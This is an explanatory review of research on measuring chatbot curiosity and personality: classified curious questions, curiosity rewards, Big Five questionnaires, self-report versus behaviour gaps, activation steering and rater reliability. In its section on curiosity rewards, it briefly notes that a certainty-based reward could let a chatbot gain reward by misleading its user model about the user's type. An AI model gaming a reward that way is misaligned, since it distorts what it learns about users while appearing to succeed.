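| Collection | Passages extracted | Real questions to the user | Curious questions | Curious share of passages | Curious share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
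| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |

The paper reports that 17–28% of all questions were curious. The counts in its appendix give 17–26% of the extracted passages, but many of those passages were not real questions. Curious questions made up 21–39% of the real questions (last column). That is still a minority in every collection, but the researchers' description of them as "rare" is a little strong for WildChat.

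Rates for individual models vary more widely. Leaving out unclear and problematic cases, 54% of GPT-4's questions were curious, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models. These models are several generations old. Borah and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking, because the models had different users who asked about different things. In WildChat, 69.5% of the questions that followed a user's argument or reasoning were curious, so a model whose users often make arguments could seem more curious than one whose users want help with spreadsheets, even if both would ask the same questions in the same conversation.

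The developer's instructions can matter even more. In a small pilot, Borah and colleagues gave gpt-5-mini 80 user messages under three prompts. With instructions to answer directly, 1.2% of its replies contained a curious question. The share rose to 52.5% with instructions to ask if needed, and to 83.8% with instructions that encouraged curious questions. A curiosity rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

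### Whether the judge applies the definition

Three annotators checked the judge's labels on 260 passages, and their agreement with it was high for this kind of judgment. They agreed on whether a question was curious in 92% of cases (kappa 0.82) and on whether the passage was a real question to the user in 87% (kappa 0.80).

The annotators agreed with each other on whether a question was curious in 80% of cases, slightly less often than they agreed with the judge. However, only 20 passages went to all three, and the researchers chose them to include unclear and problematic cases. With so few passages, the true agreement rate between annotators could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge is more consistent than people.

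Some labels look doubtful. In one of the paper's own examples, a user asked for a simpler answer about consciousness and redness, and the assistant's reply included "How, then, did redness come to exist?" The judge labelled this a curious causal question, but it reads more like a rhetorical question in an explanation, which the judge was supposed to leave out.

Because the annotators also worked from the researchers' definition, their agreement with the judge is good evidence that gpt-5-mini can apply the definition, but weak evidence that it matches what people mean when they call someone curious. Researchers could test this by showing people whole conversations without a definition, asking how curious the assistant seemed, and checking whether the ratings correlate with the share of curious questions.

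### Whether curious questions make users curious

Borah and colleagues also looked at how users replied to models' curious questions. They paired each curious question with an ordinary one from the same model family on the same broad topic, choosing the one with the most similar context, judged by features such as the length of the user's previous message, the number of questions in it and the point reached in the conversation. They then compared the users' replies, partly by counting words and questions, and partly by asking gpt-5-mini whether the user had expressed curiosity.

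The table shows how messages after curious questions differed from those after ordinary ones. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points. "Reasoning words" are expressions such as "why", "how" and "I wonder", counted per message.

| Collection | Judged curious | Contains a question | Reasoning words | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | +12.1 | +2.0 | +0.165 | +11.3 |
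| OASST1 | +1.5 | not reported | +0.085 | −0.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | +9.5 | −3.5 | +0.072 | +5.9 |
| ShareGPT | +13.7 | −1.8 | +0.084 | +3.3 |

In the three collections with real chatbots, users wrote longer messages with more reasoning words after a curious question, and the judge rated more of those messages as curious. But users did not consistently ask more questions. Some of the difference may come from users answering the question they were asked. Someone who has just read "Why did this happen?" will probably write about causes, whether or not she has become more curious.

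The researchers allowed for this by instructing the judge to label only the user's own curiosity and to mark plain answers separately. However, the same model had already classified which of the assistant's questions were curious, and the researchers told it each question's type when it labelled the user's message. That could easily make it more likely to find curiosity after a curious question. A different judge might not be truly independent either. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with the judge on 89.9% of them. This is reassuring about the labels in general, but if the judge's errors mostly favour one group, they could still account for much of the 10 to 14 point gap between the groups.

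The pairs were also imperfectly matched. Before receiving a curious question, users had written longer messages than their counterparts, by 0.19 to 0.52 standard deviations depending on the collection, and had used more reasoning words, by 0.19 to 0.48. Statisticians often treat a difference above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance. Borah and colleagues used a regression to adjust the counts of words and questions for these differences, but the judged-curiosity figures are unadjusted differences between the pairs. They also found that reasoning words increased most among users whose previous message showed the most reasoning. They suggest that curious questions may amplify an interest that users already have, but one would also expect this pattern if interested users draw curious questions from the model and would have stayed interested anyway.

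As a further check, the researchers used all the eligible ordinary questions, not just the best matches. They estimated the probability $\hat{e}$ of a curious question in each context, then gave each ordinary question a weight of $\hat{e}/(1-\hat{e})$. An ordinary question therefore counts three times as much when $\hat{e}$ is 75% as when it is 50%, which makes the comparison group's contexts more like those in which models ask curious questions. Across the collections combined, users' next messages after curious questions again contained more reasoning words and were longer, and were slightly less likely to contain any question. But the weights can correct only for features that the researchers recorded, and these capture a user's interest in the topic only as far as it shows in the previous message.

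Borah and colleagues then followed conversations over five further user messages. For the first three, the share of messages judged curious was lower after curious questions than after ordinary ones. The shares differed by only 0.1 percentage points at the fourth message, and at the fifth the share was 1.4 points higher after curious questions. All the confidence intervals include zero, so these results are not good evidence of either an early deficit or a late lead. The researchers nevertheless call the late lead encouraging and suggest that curiosity may emerge gradually.

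The first of those five messages is the user's next message, which the matched comparison also covers. The matched comparison found a clear increase there, but the other analysis found a small decrease. Curiosity that emerges gradually can't explain this difference, because the matched comparison found the increase straight away.

According to the appendices, the follow-up used a different judge (gpt-4o-mini), a broader definition of the user's curiosity, and a separate sample of conversations. The sample included only conversations that lasted long enough to follow, and people who stay for five more messages may be curious whatever the chatbot asks. It was also small, with 1,861 judged messages, or about 370 at each of the five points. If about half of those followed a curious question, the standard error of the difference would be around five percentage points.

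Chance alone is unlikely to explain the negative result. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect, but the average increase in the matched comparison was about 12 points across the three collections. If the true difference were that large, a negative result would occur only about once in a hundred tries. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different samples and concern different outcomes, but the increase seems to depend on the judge, the definition or the choice of conversations. Running both judges on both samples would help to show which. Until someone does, the claim that curious questions make users curious has weak support. A proper test would randomly assign users to receive curious or ordinary questions.

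### Preferred, engaging or useful

Borah and colleagues surveyed 50 people in the United States to find out when curious questions are welcome. They report 230 judged items, apparently counting each participant's judgment separately, since their later analysis covers 93 distinct items. Each item showed a user's message and three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. In one example, a user is thinking of changing careers but fears regretting it. The direct answer is to weigh finances, interests and skills. The ordinary question is whether the user would like a straightforward answer, and the curious question is what would be hardest to give up and what the user hopes to gain.

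Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But when asked which reply would make them more curious or more likely to continue, they chose the curious question more often. They liked reflective and exploratory questions best and causal ones least. They were also more open to questions in conversations about dilemmas and creative work than in those where the user wanted an explanation.

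The design could have biased these results in either direction. The direct answer always came first, which may have helped it. But it was the dataset's original reply, often from a much older model, while a GPT-5-series model wrote both questions, which may have helped the questions. Participants also had to choose between an answer and a question. A chatbot can give both, as in the basil example, and people who want an answer may be happy to get a question after it.

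The survey's wording also doesn't separate two reasons a user might be more likely to continue. The question may interest her, or she may still not have an answer. In the career example, she has to reply to the curious question before she gets any advice. People who choose the curious question may therefore be partly predicting behavioural engagement.

Borah and colleagues treat usefulness as a further criterion. For each participant $a$ and item $i$, they count the curious question as useful if three conditions hold:

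$$u_{ia} = 1 \quad \text{if } C_{ia}=1,\; F_{ia}=1 \text{ and } B_{ia}=0$$

Here $C$ means that the participant chose the question as the reply most likely to make them curious, $F$ that they thought a follow-up question should or could be asked, and $B$ that they found it burdensome or unsafe. The researchers called an item useful if at least two participants, and at least two thirds of those who judged it, voted it useful, and not useful if the same thresholds were met for votes against it. Of the 93 items, 18 were useful, 39 were not and 36 were ambiguous, although the researchers had picked many of the messages because a curious question seemed likely to help.

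Borah and colleagues deliberately left preference out of the formula. They cite research in which students preferred teaching that felt effective but taught them less, so a question could benefit people even if they would rather have had an answer. But the formula doesn't measure benefit either. It combines readers' opinions of a message that someone else wrote, and nobody checked whether the person considering a new career made a better decision. Training a model on preference would probably lead it to ask fewer curious questions, and training it on the likelihood of continuing would probably lead it to ask more, but neither would show whether the questions helped.

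### Rewarding a model for learning about the user

Other researchers define curiosity by what the model learns. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a chatbot with an extra reward for finding out what kind of person it is talking to. They borrow the idea from earlier work in reinforcement learning, where programs receive a bonus for exploring situations they cannot yet predict.

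Their method starts from a list of possible user types. In one example, a student learns best either from hands-on activities or from stories. A user model, which predicts the type from the conversation so far, holds a *belief*, meaning a probability for each type. In principle, each new message changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(u) \propto P(\text{message} \mid u)\, b_t(u)$$

Suppose the belief starts at 50% for each type. The chatbot, acting as a teacher, asks the student how she likes to learn, and she mentions stories. If a story learner is nine times as likely as a hands-on learner to give that reply, the belief moves to 90% for stories and 10% for hands-on activities. The user model only approximates this calculation.

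A formula $\phi$ then scores the belief. The chatbot's reward for the turn is the usual reward plus the improvement in this score, $\gamma\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Wan and colleagues consider three versions of $\phi$. The first is the probability the belief gives to the true type, minus the probability of guessing that type at random. The second uses the logarithm of the probability the belief gives to the true type. The third doesn't use the true type and rewards certainty, measured by how far the belief is from an even spread. The table gives the extra reward when the belief moves from 50% to 90% for stories, with natural logarithms and no discount.

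| Version of $\phi$ | Student prefers stories | Student prefers hands-on activities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true type | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Logarithm of that probability | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Certainty | +0.37 | +0.37 |

The certainty version gives the same reward whether the belief is right or wrong, so a chatbot could get that reward by making the user model confident in the wrong type. The other two versions avoid this, but they require knowing the user's true type. That is easy with simulated users, because the researchers choose their type, but much harder with real users.

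Rewarding the improvement also stops the chatbot from earning more by drawing out the conversation. If it received the first version of $\phi$ at every turn, it would earn 4.0 for holding a belief of 90% for ten turns. With the improvement as the reward, it earns 0.4 once and nothing after that. Wan and colleagues rely on an earlier mathematical result that a bonus of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run. The bonus only helps the chatbot find that behaviour during training, when the usual reward comes at the end of a conversation and gives little indication of which early question helped. Without a bonus, a chatbot teaching students who mostly like hands-on activities may never learn to ask what they prefer, because starting with an activity is usually right.

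The researchers tested the method on two tasks, with other language models playing the users. In one, the chatbot taught students with different learning styles. In the other, it recommended an exercise strategy to people whose age, personality and injuries affected which strategy was best.

For the teaching task, Wan and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, compare pairs of conversations on personalisation and conversation quality. They report that their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations, both at drawing out students' preferences and adapting to them. However, a judge can mistake a show of interest in the student for real adaptation. Both tasks also used only simulated users, and a model assigned a learning style will probably describe it more readily than a real student, who may not know how she learns best.

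The reward and Borah and colleagues' classification can rate the same question in opposite ways. Asking a student how she prefers to learn can earn the reward, but might well be classified as an ordinary context request. Asking her what assumptions she is making is classified as curious, but earns no reward unless her answer helps to reveal her type. A fitness chatbot can earn the reward by asking about age and injuries, which a judge using the classification might label as privacy probing.

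## How is a model's personality measured?

Suppose the user with the limp basil finds her chatbot warm but a little timid. A researcher could check this impression by giving the chatbot a personality questionnaire, asking other people to read and rate its chats, or counting something in the text, such as exclamation marks or apologies. The model's answers to the questionnaire are its *self-report*. The readers' ratings measure *perceived personality*, the traits that observers attribute to a model from its text, with no claim about inner states. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) lists questionnaires, analysis of the generated text and automatic classification of the text by trait as the usual methods. In automatic classification, a classifier or an LLM judge replaces the human reader.

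The three kinds of measure can give different results. For example, a model can rate itself 5 out of 5 for warmth and use more exclamation marks than any other model, while readers find its replies cold.

### Giving a personality test to a model

Psychologists most often describe personality using five broad dimensions, called the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person taking a Big Five test rates how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them, and their score on each dimension is the average of their ratings for that dimension.

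Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, make a detailed case for giving such tests to language models. They gave 18 models, all now several generations old, a test with 300 statements and a shorter one with 44. Each prompt contained one statement, the answer scale and a short biography for the model to adopt, such as one about someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. The researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, from options such as the numbers 1 to 5, instead of having it write one. Because each statement had its own prompt, earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. The researchers combined 50 biographies with different wordings of the instructions to get 1,250 sets of answers from each model, as if 1,250 people had taken the test.

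The researchers then checked these answers much as psychologists check a new test. A model's extraversion score on the long test should correlate with its extraversion score on the short one, and on average this correlation should be at least 0.40 higher than the correlations with other traits. The scores should also correlate with 11 tests of related qualities at least as strongly as they do in people. The evidence that the scores were valid was strongest for larger models that developers had trained to follow instructions. When the researchers used adjectives in the prompt to raise or lower a trait, the models' social media posts changed to match.

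A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the method the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots, but the researchers validated something narrower. They needed the biographies to create variation in the answers, so the correlations mainly show that a model playing a character answers consistently as that character, not that the test can be used to tell which of two models is more agreeable. The 11 related tests were also questionnaires, so they are weak evidence by Campbell and Fiske's standard of agreement between unlike methods. The social media posts are better evidence, but they also concern characters the researchers had specified.

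### Whether the test can tell models apart

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed the content validity of five Big Five tests, meaning how well the statements suit the quality they are meant to measure. The original statements, written for people, did not reach an adequate standard, but statements adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best test to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score would barely help to predict it.

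Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A person can easily be outgoing and disorganised, but among these models any two of the four traits shared at least 0.92² ≈ 85% of their variance. Calling one model more agreeable than another is therefore nearly the same as calling it more conscientious. Part of the overlap may be social desirability. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to behave as assistants, and the training seemed to move their scores towards traits that people admire.

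Models may still have stable differences when the variance share is only 3%, because that share depends on what else varies in the test. A researcher who averages enough answers can measure even a small difference accurately. But a share this small is a poor basis for publishing a personality profile of each model, especially from a single run.

Some of the scores also come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Test designers include opposite statements to catch this, and reverse the score on one of them. On a 1-to-5 scale, a model that answers 4 to both gets 4 for "extraverted" and 6 − 4 = 2 for "introverted", which average to 3. A model that gives the neutral answer to both also scores 3, so the average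 alone doesn't show that the first model's answers contradicted each other. After giving 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks to test personality and risk preference, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) concluded that *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

### Following the prompt and following the conversation

Even if a model's questionnaire answers change with its prompt, they may poorly predict how it behaves in conversation. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play 100 characters. They set each character's Big Five traits on a scale from 1 to 6 and put matching adjectives in the prompt, such as "timid" and "silent" for low extraversion. Each character filled in a 50-statement questionnaire about itself. It also talked with 15 other GPT-4o characters, cast as its friends, relatives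 and colleagues, who then rated its personality with the same questionnaire. People also read some of the conversations and gave their own ratings.

The table gives rank correlations, which compare how two measures order the characters. For the observers, it uses the average of all 15 ratings.

| Trait | Prompt and self-report | Prompt and observers | People and self-report | People and observers |
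|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The self-reports matched the prompt almost perfectly, so checking them only against the prompt would have made the questionnaire look excellent. But people who read the conversations often judged the characters' personalities differently. The self-reports agreed least with readers on openness, the trait closest to curiosity, where characters with higher self-reported scores tended to seem slightly less open to readers. The observers' ratings matched the human ratings better than the self-reports did on three traits and about as well on the other two. There were few human ratings, so the individual figures are uncertain.

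*The Personality Illusion* reports a similar pattern in 18 models that took questionnaires and then did realistic tasks drawn from psychology, which are less artificial than conversations between two copies of GPT-4o. Prompts that gave a model a personality changed its answers about itself much more than they changed what it did, and the answers rarely predicted its behaviour.

Perceived personality has a different weakness, because it depends on what the model is doing. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 make small talk, sell electronics or shop for electronics, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate its personality. Even when the prompt didn't mention personality, the model scored higher for conscientiousness in the shop and higher for openness in small talk. In one comparison, the role accounted for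 about 42% of the variation in openness, while an instruction to be highly open accounted for 25%. A second judge, from OpenAI, gave broadly similar ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. Nagao and colleagues caution that agreement between judges does not show that people would have the same impressions.

### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

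The gap between self-report and behaviour could mean that the Big Five are the wrong traits to ask about. A chatbot might accurately report how often it refuses requests, even if its answers about parties are worthless. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questionnaire items about what chatbots do. Most were statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. He gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation.

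Contreras then used factor analysis to look for groups of statements that models tend to answer alike. He found five, covering 100 of the 240 agree-or-disagree statements, and named them Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. The scales looked excellent by the usual internal standards. Models answered the statements within each scale consistently (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was at least 0.93), and their scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or more. The choice of five groups is less certain, because 25 models are very few for sorting 240 statements, and a standard statistical rule suggested 19 groups.

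Contreras wrote 20 everyday user messages that invited the behaviours without asking for them, and collected five replies to each message from every model, 2,500 in all. He recruited 151 people online, who made 906 ratings of 300 of the replies on all five qualities. Three LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the full set, each skipping replies from its own company's models. The table compares the average scores of the 25 models.

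| Quality | A high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
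| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Models' self-reports had almost no relation to how people rated them (average correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this, because even with that noise the correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, far above most of the observed values. People and judges also agreed moderately well with each other, which would be very unlikely if the human ratings were random.

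Self-report and people's ratings differ most clearly on Guardedness. Of the five traits, it had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and the judges, yet models' self-reports did not predict people's ratings of it. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed the model nearly two standard deviations below average on Guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reports of it correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, about 70% of the maximum that noise allows, but in a sample of 25 that could be chance.

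This is strong evidence against using Contreras's questionnaire to predict behaviour, and it makes the choice of traits a less likely explanation for the earlier failures. It may not count against every kind of self-report. The agree-or-disagree statements and the 60 situations produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07, even though Contreras wrote both to measure the same qualities. A model's self-report therefore depends heavily on the question format, and another format might predict behaviour better.

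### When a judge agrees with the model but people don't

Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would probably have thought it worked.

Contreras suspects a shared error. Suppose that a single quality, real responsiveness, were the only thing linking the three sets of scores, and that it correlated with self-report at $a$, with the judges' ratings at $b$ and with people's ratings at $c$, none of them negative. The correlations between the scores would then be $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$. Since $b^2$ cannot be more than 1,

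$$ac \;\geq\; (ab)(bc) = 0.53 \times 0.59 \approx 0.31$$

Self-reports and people's ratings should therefore have correlated at 0.31 or more. The observed correlation was 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and the judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack. One possibility is that models from different companies have learned similar ideas of how a good assistant sounds. A model might then agree that it adapts to its users, and a judge might rate it highly for using phrases that usually go with adapting, while a reader notices that the advice would have suited anyone. Adding judges from other companies wouldn't expose this error if those judges made it too.

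Contreras tested whether the length of replies, their formatting and their exclamation marks explained the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings, but adjusting for these raised the correlation to 0.67. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between self-report and people's ratings only from 0.18 to 0.26. These correlations can't establish whether the judges are mistaken or whether people, reading a handful of replies for US$2.50 a session, missed some real adaptation.

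Twenty-five models are too few to show that the pattern is real. The confidence interval for 0.18 runs from −0.21 to 0.46 and the one for 0.53 from 0.32 to 0.72, so the two overlap. A test for comparing related correlations gave a p-value of 0.042 for the difference, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But such a gap could have appeared on any of five qualities. If there were no real differences and the five were independent, about 19% of studies would produce at least one p-value that low (1 − 0.958⁵). The shortfall from the minimum of 0.31 could also be chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The models are not fully independent either, because several come from the same developers and probably share training data and methods. Contreras calls the result suggestive and estimates that he would need about 50 models just to confirm a correlation of 0.40 reliably.

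### What counting words adds

Contreras also counted features of the text, which requires no raters. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the average number of words in a model's replies. LLM judges' ratings of Verbosity correlated with the word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. Contreras takes the judges' higher correlation as an example of their known tendency to give too much weight to length.

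Much of the difference may be noise in people's ratings, however. Their ratings of Verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that raises their correlation with length to 0.44/√0.31 ≈ 0.79, close to the judges' uncorrected 0.87. People also rated only about 12 replies per model, while the judges rated 100. So it isn't clear that the judges relied on length much more than people did. Even so, word count accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the judges' scores (0.87² ≈ 0.76), so their ratings may give a developer little more information than a word count would. Verbosity was supposed to mean additions that the user had not asked for, so a long answer to a question that needs one should not count as verbose.

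Text measures can also fail outright. A count of phrases associated with refusing was meant to measure Guardedness, but models that used more of these phrases got lower Guardedness ratings from people, with a correlation of −0.42. Although the count was perfectly repeatable, it evidently did not measure caution as people saw it, so Contreras didn't use it to test self-report.

### Exaggerated traits are easier to agree on

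Another recent study found far better agreement between judges and people. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, developed a way to change a model's personality while it is running, without further training. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Feng and colleagues had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, and again under instructions to suppress it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a direction $v$ for the trait. They could then add a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at one layer of the model:

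$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The effects can be extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, an LLM judge scored the unsteered model 45 for being outgoing and 3 for being careless. At $\alpha = 2$, the scores rose to 98 and 96.

The researchers compared two LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three experts who had doctorates in AI and sociology. They used ten traits, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, and generated 200 replies by asking five questions per trait at four values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. The experts rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the value of $\alpha$, and the LLM judges did the same. For every trait, both judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with the experts' average.

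The wide range of the replies could account for much of this success. Suppose the judge and the experts' average each contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the true strength of the trait varies between replies with a standard deviation of $s$. The expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 0.3^2}$$

If steering spreads the replies out so that $s = 1$, the correlation is 0.92. If the replies come from ordinary models and $s = 0.3$, it falls to 0.50, which is about the average correlation Contreras found between people and judges. The raters in this example are equally accurate in both cases, but the same amount of error makes small differences harder to detect.

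That shows only that the range could explain the contrast. The two studies also differed in other ways that probably matter. Feng and colleagues used experts with a detailed scoring guide and compared individual replies on familiar human traits. Contreras used members of the public and compared the average scores of whole models on less familiar qualities such as Deference.

The *PERSONA* results offer only a weak test of whether agreement depends on the range of scores. In a separate set of replies, steering moved some traits much less than others. Across the full range of $\alpha$, scores for self-interest rose only from 5 to 21 out of 100, while those for nervousness rose from 7 to 97. If the range of scores were decisive, the judges should agree with the experts much less on self-interest, but their correlations with the experts were 0.89 and 0.90, compared with 0.93 and 0.94 for nervousness.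 The difference is in the expected direction but small, and with only 20 replies per trait it could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the two sets, so self-interest may have varied more in the replies that the experts rated.

The experts' ratings include 50 replies with no steering. These are too few to analyse trait by trait, but Feng and colleagues could pool them, subtract each trait's average and check whether the judges still agree with the experts on the remaining differences. A larger study, with unsteered replies from many models and the same experts and scoring guide, would separate the effect of the range of scores from the effect of the raters. Until someone runs it, the 0.87 is good evidence that judges can recognise a strong trait, but much weaker evidence that they can rank two ordinary models.

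### What developers train for

Developers change a model's personality a little at a time, so they usually need to rank ordinary models. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes *character training*, the part of a model's later training in which developers shape its personality, values and how it replies. Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 and named curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits it wanted. Lambert notes that the same methods can instil any trait, including bad ones.

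Amanda Askell of Anthropic described the procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes. She writes descriptions of the traits the model should have. The model then generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies to each, and acts as an LLM judge, ranking the replies by how well they fit the description. Developers use these rankings to train the model. No people rate the replies, although Anthropic has said that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. If models share an idea of curiosity that people don't, this training would reinforce it, and a second model asked to check the result might approve it.

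According to Lambert, public research has barely explored character training as of mid-2026. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities it weakens, how best to study it, or how much more users prefer the resulting models in blind comparisons. He adds that its effects are often too small to detect easily with existing benchmarks. Developers have no agreed measure of a trait such as curiosity, so one might report a questionnaire score for openness, another the share of curious questions, and a third an LLM judge's rating. These measures could rank the same models differently.

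## How well do human raters agree on these qualities?

Researchers usually treat people's ratings as the standard for checking questionnaires, word counts and LLM judges. But these ratings can be noisy, as they were for verbosity in Contreras's study, and raters differ in what they know about the conversation. For example, the user with the limp basil knows whether she enjoyed her chat, but a stranger reading it afterwards has to guess.

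### Who the raters are and what they can know

Some ratings come from users, who score their own conversations, often with only a thumbs-up. Others come from crowd workers, whom researchers recruit through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and pay by the task. Companies such as Meta also use trained annotators, who follow written guidelines over many batches of work.

Experts are another option, though it is unclear what makes someone an expert on enjoyment. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon chatbot competition in which the "experts" were volunteers from Amazon's staff. These volunteers and ordinary users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, scored how coherent and engaging the chatbots were. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.93, but the staff's scores were 20% lower on average. The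 choice of group therefore seems to affect the chatbots' scores more than their ranking, although Amazon did not say how many judgments the correlation covered.

A user knows what she wanted and how the chat felt, but may not know whether the advice was right or whether another chatbot would have done better. Crowd workers who chat with a model also experience it first-hand, but they are doing a paid task, may have no real problem to solve and can't simply leave when they get bored. Someone who reads a finished chat can compare it with many others, but has to infer from the text whether the user enjoyed it. A user who wrote "ok thanks" and left may have been satisfied or fed up. Someone who compares two replies can say which he prefers, but the user might have preferred the other.

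Researchers often try to close this gap by asking readers to imagine that they are the user. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) did this with three outside annotators per conversation. The team also collected the users' own ratings because it was unsure whether outsiders' judgments reflect what users prefer.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, shows how outside raters can agree with each other and still miss some of what a user needs. A language model that knew everything the user needed played the user and rated its satisfaction. Two people rated the same results from the conversation, the final answer and the open browser tabs. They agreed more with an outside LLM judge (kappa 0.52 and 0.60, with partial credit for near misses) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings were better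 at separating successful results from failures. The people and the judge probably agreed partly because they had the same limited view. Because a simulated user can't enjoy anything, this isn't evidence that outside raters miss a user's feelings.

### Reading a finished chat

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers agree. Crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, taking the point of view of the person looking for a film. After 7 of the 124 workers were excluded for careless work, each conversation had about five ratings on each of 18 qualities.

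The table shows the reliability of the ratings for four of these qualities. The last column shows how many raters would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.75, calculated with the formula for averages. The researchers call reliability above 0.75 good.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 | 9 |
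| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Readers agreed most on whether the recommendations had worked and least on the social qualities, which are closest to warmth and personality. With one rater, only 12% of the variation in humanness scores came from differences between conversations. But both speakers in every conversation were people, so the conversations may have differed little in humanness. Readers would probably agree more if some of the speakers were chatbots.

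Müller and colleagues also report a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities under a simpler calculation, which they attribute to some raters being harsher than others. That explanation is doubtful. Differences in harshness already count as error in the table's figures, so the two calculations should give nearly the same result, as they do for the remaining quality, transparency (0.22 in both). The zeros probably come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

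The ratings also showed a halo effect, with satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again rising and falling together. Rapport and humanness correlated less with the other ratings. Müller and colleagues take this to mean that readers treat them as separate qualities, but noisy ratings also tend to correlate less with other ratings, even when they don't measure a separate quality.

### Chatting first and rating afterwards

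Having people rate their own chats avoids the guesswork, but early attempts went badly. In ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, people chatted live with the entries and rated them. The organisers discarded the results because many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or did not follow the instructions.

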